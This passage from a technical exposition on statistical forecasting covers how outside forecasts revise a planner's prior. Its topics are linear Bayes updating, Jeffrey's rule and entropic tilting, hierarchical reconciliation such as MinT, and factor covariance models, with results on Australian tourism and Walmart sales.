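| Adopt it ($\rho = 1$) | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.450 |
| Trust it partly ($\rho = 0.5$) | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 0.994 | 0.488 |
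| Treat 0.1 as a measurement with error variance 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.026 | 0.474 | 0.868 | 0.237 |
| Take A to be exactly 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.750 | 0 |

Treating the report as a measurement halves the variance of A, whereas adopting it reduces the variance by only a tenth. As with the expert densities earlier, adopting the report is right only if the forecaster has already used the planner's prior. In that case, the new data behind the report must have been weak, equivalent to a measurement of 1 with an error variance of 9. Putting that measurement into the linear Bayes formulas gives the same means, variances and covariance as adopting the report.

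The order of the forecasts matters when the planner adopts them, but not when the planner treats them as evidence. Suppose the planner adopts the report on A and then a report that B has mean 0 and variance 1. The second report lowers B's mean from 0.05 to 0, which lowers A's mean from 0.1 to 0.077, so A's mean no longer matches the first report. In the opposite order, the report on B changes nothing and A ends with a mean of 0.1.

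Sometimes the outside figure is a hypothetical rather than a forecast, as when a manager asks what sales of each product would look like if the total reached 230. West (2021), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, argues that ordinary conditioning is generally unjustified for such imposed totals, because it treats the total as a random draw from the planner's own model.

The difference can affect the variances. For a normal prior, fixing the total at any value leaves kettles with a variance of 19.7. For a joint Student $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same moments, the variance is 15 if the total is 180 and 65 if it is 230. An actual total of 230 would suggest a volatile month, as the surprising forecasts did in the earlier $t$ example, but the manager's choice of a round number does not suggest volatility.

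West proposes choosing the item forecasts that minimise expected loss and add up to the required total. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors, the difference between the required total and the sum of the original forecasts is split equally among the items, whatever the covariances. For a total of 200, the forecasts are 110 kettles and 90 toasters. These are reasonable to publish if they have to match a budget, but they aren't the planner's expectations of each item given that total.

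### Jeffrey's rule and entropic tilting

With $\rho = 1$, the planner replaces the distribution of the forecast quantity and keeps every distribution conditional on it. This is Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If $h(a)$ is the new density, the revised density for the items is

$$p^*(r) = \int p(r|a)\,h(a)\,da.$$

The two-step formulas give the mean and variance of this density when the conditional mean of $r$ is linear in $a$ and the conditional variance is constant, as in a joint normal distribution. When only means and covariances are available, the formulas are the counterpart of Jeffrey's rule.

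Jeffrey's rule is easy to apply to simulated futures. *Entropic Tilting of Forecasts to SPF Histograms* (Clark and Mertens, 2025) gives an example in which 60 per cent of a model's simulations have inflation above 2 per cent, but the probability from a survey is 50 per cent. The analyst multiplies the weight of every simulation above 2 per cent by 5/6 and of every other simulation by 5/4. If each simulation also includes unemployment and growth, the new weights revise those forecasts too.

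Clark and Mertens derive these weights from entropic tilting, which looks for the distribution closest to the original among all those that meet some stated requirements. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new density $p^*$ from the original $p$, the average of $\log(p^*/p)$ under $p^*$. If the requirements fix the expectations of some functions $s(r)$, the solution is

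$$p^*(r) \propto p(r)\,\exp\bigl(\tau^\top s(r)\bigr),$$

where the analyst chooses the numbers in $\tau$ so that the expectations come out right. Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, give a short proof. Let $w$ be any other density that meets the requirements. Since $\log(p^*/p)$ is a constant plus $\tau^\top s(r)$, it has the same expectation under $w$ as under $p^*$. The divergence of $w$ from $p$ is therefore the divergence of $w$ from $p^*$ plus the divergence of $p^*$ from $p$. The first of these can't be negative, so $w$ can't be closer to $p$ than $p^*$ is.

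To tilt a normal prior to a new mean and variance for $a$, the analyst uses $s(r) = (a, a^2)$. The exponential factor then depends only on $a$, so tilting leaves the distribution of the items given $a$ unchanged. Multiplying the normal density of $a$ by the exponential of a quadratic gives another normal density, with the required mean and variance. Tilting to $\hat f$ and $\hat q$ therefore gives the same answer as the two-step method with $\rho = 1$. In the two-item example, both methods give means of 0.1 and 0.05 and variances of 0.9 and 0.975.

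If the analyst has only a point forecast and tilts to the mean alone, the exponent is linear in $a$, which shifts the normal density without changing its width. The means in the example still become 0.1 and 0.05, but both variances stay at 1 and the covariance at 0.5. Given the same point forecast, linear Bayes estimation would reduce the variance by an amount that depends on the forecast's skill. Tilting to the mean alone therefore represents a skilful forecast poorly when the remaining uncertainty matters.

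Tilting preserves the variance only for some distributions. Tallman and West show that tilting a Poisson distribution to a new mean gives another Poisson distribution, whose variance equals the new mean. They also suggest interpreting the divergence as the expected log Bayes factor for the tilted distribution if that distribution is correct. Shifting the planner's expected total from 180 to 200 gives a divergence of 20²/(2 × 244) = 0.82. With even prior odds, that corresponds to a probability of 0.69 for the tilted distribution, so the two distributions are hard to tell apart from one month's sales.

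### Surveys and central bank models

Central bank economists use tilting because their models forecast many variables jointly while surveys cover only a few. They usually want to bring in news that the survey respondents knew but that the model's data don't include. Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman introduced tilting to economic forecasting in 2005.

Clark and Mertens tested this on quarterly US forecasts from 1996 to 2025. Their model covers economic growth, unemployment, core inflation and the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes histograms for the first three but not for interest rates, so the survey can change the interest rate forecasts only through the model's links between interest rates and the other variables. The histograms cover whole years, and tilting divides each annual revision among the quarters.

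Matching several histograms at once takes repeated adjustment, because matching one can disturb another, just as adopting a report on B disturbed the earlier report on A. Clark and Mertens cycle through the histograms until all match. Many combinations of bins contain no simulations, because eight histograms with ten bins each have 100 million combinations.

On average, tilting made the quarterly forecasts more accurate. The gains came from the years around the Great Recession and the outbreak of COVID-19, and most of the useful information was in the unemployment histograms for one to three years ahead. In more normal periods, the survey didn't improve the forecasts. A planner with a good model may therefore gain little from tilting to routine surveys, but a lot when a survey reflects a shock that isn't yet in the model's data.

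Tilting is also most likely to fail when shocks are large. Reweighting can't create outcomes the model never simulated, and it gives most simulations almost no weight when the target is far from the model's forecast. If the mean of a normal forecast moves by $d$ standard deviations, the effective sample size of $n$ equally weighted simulations falls to about $n e^{-d^2}$. Moving the planner's expected total from 180 to 200 is a shift of 1.28 standard deviations, which reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 to about 1,900. A shift of three standard deviations reduces it to about one.

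*A robust approach to tilting*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Montes-Galdón, Paredes and Wolf, examines a forecast made in early 2020 for growth in the last quarter of that year. Survey respondents expected a fall of 2.8 per cent, with a variance of about 15.3. The bank's combination of models, which had almost no data on the pandemic, still forecast growth. The actual fall was around 5 per cent. Tilting the model forecast to the survey's moments produced irregular densities, because the model simulations included too few deep recessions.

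The paper's alternative is to fit a skewed $t$ distribution that meets the survey's targets and otherwise stays close to the model's forecast. This distribution always has a single peak, and in this case it gave a smooth density with a long lower tail. To revise other variables, however, the analyst still has to reweight the model's simulations. A shortage of simulated recessions therefore remains a problem, because the fitted curve can't supply the missing information about how those variables behave in a crisis. The paper also illustrates the method on a few examples instead of scoring it over many quarters.

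### Forecasts that don't add up

Many organisations forecast every level separately, so the forecast of the total differs from the sum of the item forecasts. Reconciliation adjusts the forecasts until they add up. It can also improve accuracy, since totals are smoother than their parts and often have clearer trends and seasonal patterns.

Corani, Azzimonti and colleagues (2019) treat reconciliation as a Bayesian revision in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Hierarchical Forecast via Bayes' Rule*. They use the item forecasts as the prior mean and the covariances of those forecasts' past errors as the prior variance. They then treat the forecasts of totals as noisy measurements of sums of items. For normal distributions, the linear Bayes formula gives the revised forecasts.

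Suppose the planner forecasts sales of 100 kettles and 80 toasters, and a separate model forecasts a total of 190 with an error variance of 122. If that error is uncorrelated with sales, the variance of the total forecast is 244 + 122 = 366. The weights are 140/366 for kettles and 104/366 for toasters, so the 10-unit gap between the model's total and the planner's total of 180 raises the item forecasts to 103.8 and 82.8. The reconciled total is 186.7, between the two original totals.

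The result matches minimum-trace reconciliation, usually called MinT, which Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman published in 2019. MinT chooses weights that minimise the sum of the error variances over all series, among rules that add no bias. If $\hat y$ contains the forecasts of all the totals and items, $W$ is the covariance matrix of their errors and $S$ is the matrix that builds every series from the items, the reconciled items are

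$$\tilde r = (S^\top W^{-1}S)^{-1}S^\top W^{-1}\hat y.$$

When the errors in the totals are uncorrelated with the errors in the items, this is the precision form of the linear Bayes formulas. Corani and colleagues prove that the point forecasts also match when the errors are correlated.

The correlated case is important in practice because an unexpected event can raise most sales but not be reflected in the forecast of the total, so high sales go with negative errors in that forecast. In the example, suppose the forecast of the total is calibrated and its errors have covariances of −70 with kettle sales and −52 with toaster sales. The correct revision then raises the total by the full 10 units, giving 105.7 kettles and 84.3 toasters. If the planner assumes the errors are uncorrelated with sales, the revision moves each item only two-thirds as far, and the planner reports a variance of 81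 for the total when the expected squared error is 136.

Corani and colleagues found that allowing for the correlation gave more accurate probabilistic forecasts than ignoring it. They also note that their update has the same form as the correction step of a Kalman filter. The standard filter assumes that the measurement noise is uncorrelated with the state, but a more general version allows them to be correlated.

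*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that MinT is a separate Bates–Granger combination for each item. In the example with uncorrelated errors, kettles have a direct forecast of 100 and an indirect one of 190 − 80 = 110. Their errors have variances of 100 and 186 and a covariance of −40, so the minimum-variance weight on the indirect forecast is 140/366, and the combination is again 103.8. This is easier to explain to a store manager than a matrix projection, because each adjustment comes from an alternative forecast the manager can see.

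MinT requires one forecast for every series, whereas the West–Harrison approach can use several forecasts of one series and none of another. MinT also requires error covariances for each forecast horizon, which are hard to estimate for long horizons. A common workaround is to assume that every entry of the covariance matrix grows by the same factor as the horizon lengthens. This factor cancels out of the reconciled means but not the variances, so the means can be sound even when the stated uncertainty is badly wrong.

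In *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026) note that MinT can make forecasts at some levels less accurate even when it reduces the overall error. They add a penalty for inconsistent totals when fitting the forecasting models. This avoids estimating separate covariances for later horizons, but it makes the forecasts only approximately consistent.

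### Covariances for thousands of items

All these revisions depend on the prior covariances, and small correlations between items can account for most of the variance of their total. Hollyman and colleagues (2022) take an example from West and Harrison with 1,000 products. Each product's demand is its own mean plus a shared factor with variance 1 and separate noise with variance 99. The shared factor accounts for 1 per cent of each product's variance, so a forecaster looking at one product could reasonably ignore it. In the total, the factor contributes 1,000² = 1,000,000 to the variance and the noise contributes 99,000. Treating the products as uncorrelated would give the total a standard deviation of 316 instead of 1,048.

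The factor matters just as much for revisions. Suppose each product's demand has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 1 with the demand for each of the other 999 products. If a forecast raises one product's expected demand by 10 units, each of the others rises by 0.1 and the total rises by about 110. An exact forecast of the total would lower each product's variance only to 98.9, so it would be very useful for planning warehouse space but would barely help with stocking any one product.

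A factor model builds this structure into the covariance matrix:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \Delta\,\Sigma\,\Delta^\top + D,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a few factors, $\Delta$ contains each item's sensitivity to each factor, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the variance specific to each item. For 30,490 items, an unrestricted covariance matrix has about 465 million distinct entries. With ten factors, the model needs about 335,000 numbers, and each new product adds only eleven. In exchange, the analyst assumes that two products are related only through the factors. This would miss, for example, two brands of kettle that take sales from each other.

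The 2022 paper estimates hidden factors by repeated simulation, which becomes impractical for very large collections of items. The 2024 paper uses observed totals, such as sales by department, as the factors and lets each item's sensitivity to them drift over time. A Kalman filter can then update the items separately and in parallel.

The 2024 method also simplifies the revision. It sets $\rho = 1$ when it splits each forecast of a total among the items, and a later regression estimates how much weight to give each resulting item forecast. The regression for an item uses only its own forecast and those of the totals that contain it, so a forecast of A doesn't directly revise B, unlike in the two-item example. The paper justifies this on the grounds that real covariances are noisy estimates and each item usually has its own forecast. This is sensible for a complete set of forecasts, but it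 would waste information if only one product had a forecast.

### Results on tourism and retail sales

In the 2022 paper, Hollyman and colleagues tested the linear Bayes approach on monthly Australian domestic tourism. They used twelve factors, with one for the whole country, four for purposes of travel and seven for states. Each forecast used the previous 96 months of data, and the test covered 131 starting months and horizons of up to a year.

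The table gives the percentage by which each method reduced squared error compared with a seasonal average. Each figure is a mean over forecasts 1 to 12 months ahead. The simple combination averages consistent sets of forecasts from different levels without estimating a large covariance matrix.

| Level | Unreconciled | MinT | Simple combination | Linear Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 48.3 | 48.9 | 47.5 | 50.2 |
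| Australia, by purpose | 33.8 | 34.8 | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| States | 28.0 | 29.8 | 29.2 | 30.4 |
| Zones | 11.3 | 14.1 | 15.3 | 17.0 |
| Regions | 5.1 | 8.9 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| Regions, by purpose | −0.1 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

Linear Bayes was best at every level shown except national travel by purpose, where it was slightly worse than no reconciliation. At the most detailed level, the simple combination achieved most of this improvement without a covariance model. The covariance model seems to have helped more with the national total, where the simple combination did worse than the original forecasts.

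Scores for the whole forecast distribution were less one-sided. Linear Bayes scored best for the full collection of series, but MinT scored about 2 per cent better for the national total. The fitted weights suggested that forecasting the most detailed series separately added little, although it took the most time.

The 2024 paper used 525 tourism series. Hollyman and colleagues trained the prior model on 96 months of data, then made monthly updates. They tried priors that adapted to new data at slow, medium and fast speeds, with and without outside forecasts. The table gives root-mean-square errors as percentages of the error from adding up the item forecasts.

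| Method | Australia, 1 quarter ahead | Australia, 4 quarters ahead | Regions by purpose, 1 quarter ahead | Regions by purpose, 4 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinT | 85.5 | 89.0 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| Slow prior alone | 96.7 | 99.2 | 92.0 | 88.8 |
| Slow prior with forecasts | 89.8 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 88.6 |
| Medium prior alone | 80.5 | 79.7 | 92.6 | 89.2 |
| Medium prior with forecasts | 81.0 | 81.0 | 92.3 | 89.3 |
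| Fast prior alone | 88.2 | 89.0 | 109.7 | 108.9 |
| Fast prior with forecasts | 81.8 | 80.9 | 101.0 | 99.6 |

(The rows with forecasts use slowly changing combination weights for the medium prior and fast-changing ones for the other two. The paper gives somewhat higher errors for the fast prior alone in another table.)

Outside forecasts made almost no difference to the medium prior, which already beat MinT. They helped much more when the prior adapted too quickly or, for the national total, too slowly. Since nobody knows the best speed in advance, the revision is useful protection against a poor choice, but in the table, accuracy depends more on a good prior model than on the revision.

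The retail test used daily Walmart sales from 2011 to 2016. The data covered 3,049 products and contained 42,840 series, of which 30,490 each tracked one product in one store. The researchers divided the series into an upper part and 70 smaller groups because inverting a single covariance matrix for all of them would have been too slow. They forecast the coming week's sales over more than 170 weeks.

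Their benchmark was exponential smoothing of each item, with the forecasts added up to give the totals. It is a strong benchmark, since about 92 per cent of entrants in a forecasting competition with the same data failed to beat it. The revised forecasts were typically about 2 per cent more accurate for individual items but not consistently better for the highest totals. A score based on means and variances improved by about 20 per cent across the eight most detailed of the twelve levels, but the benchmark treated the items' errors as uncorrelated, so it was bound to understate the uncertainty of many totals. The test shows that the method is practical for large retailers. It doesn't show that the method is more accurate than MinT, the main alternative, because the researchers didn't run MinT at this scale.

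### Uncertain covariances

A factor model reduces the number of covariances to estimate, but the planner still treats the estimates as exact. In *t-Rec*, Azzimonti, Carrara and colleagues instead put a prior distribution on the error covariance matrix. With normal errors and an inverse-Wishart prior, a standard family for covariance matrices, the reconciled forecast has a multivariate Student $t$ distribution. Its formula is exact, so the method needs no simulation.

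One example uses 60 months of data on overnight stays in Switzerland and its 26 cantons to forecast the next month. Both MinT and the new method moved the national forecast closer to the outcome, and the new method also gave a wider distribution. The usual estimate of the correlation between national errors and those of Graubünden, the canton with the most stays, was 0.62, while the Bayesian estimate averaged 0.73.

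That gap affects how far a forecast of one part moves the whole. If news raised the forecast for Graubünden by one standard deviation, the national forecast would rise by 0.62 standard deviations with one estimate and 0.73 with the other, almost a fifth more. One month isn't enough to tell which estimate is better, but 60 months is a short record for 27 related series, so the wider distribution is probably more realistic for a planner with a similar record.
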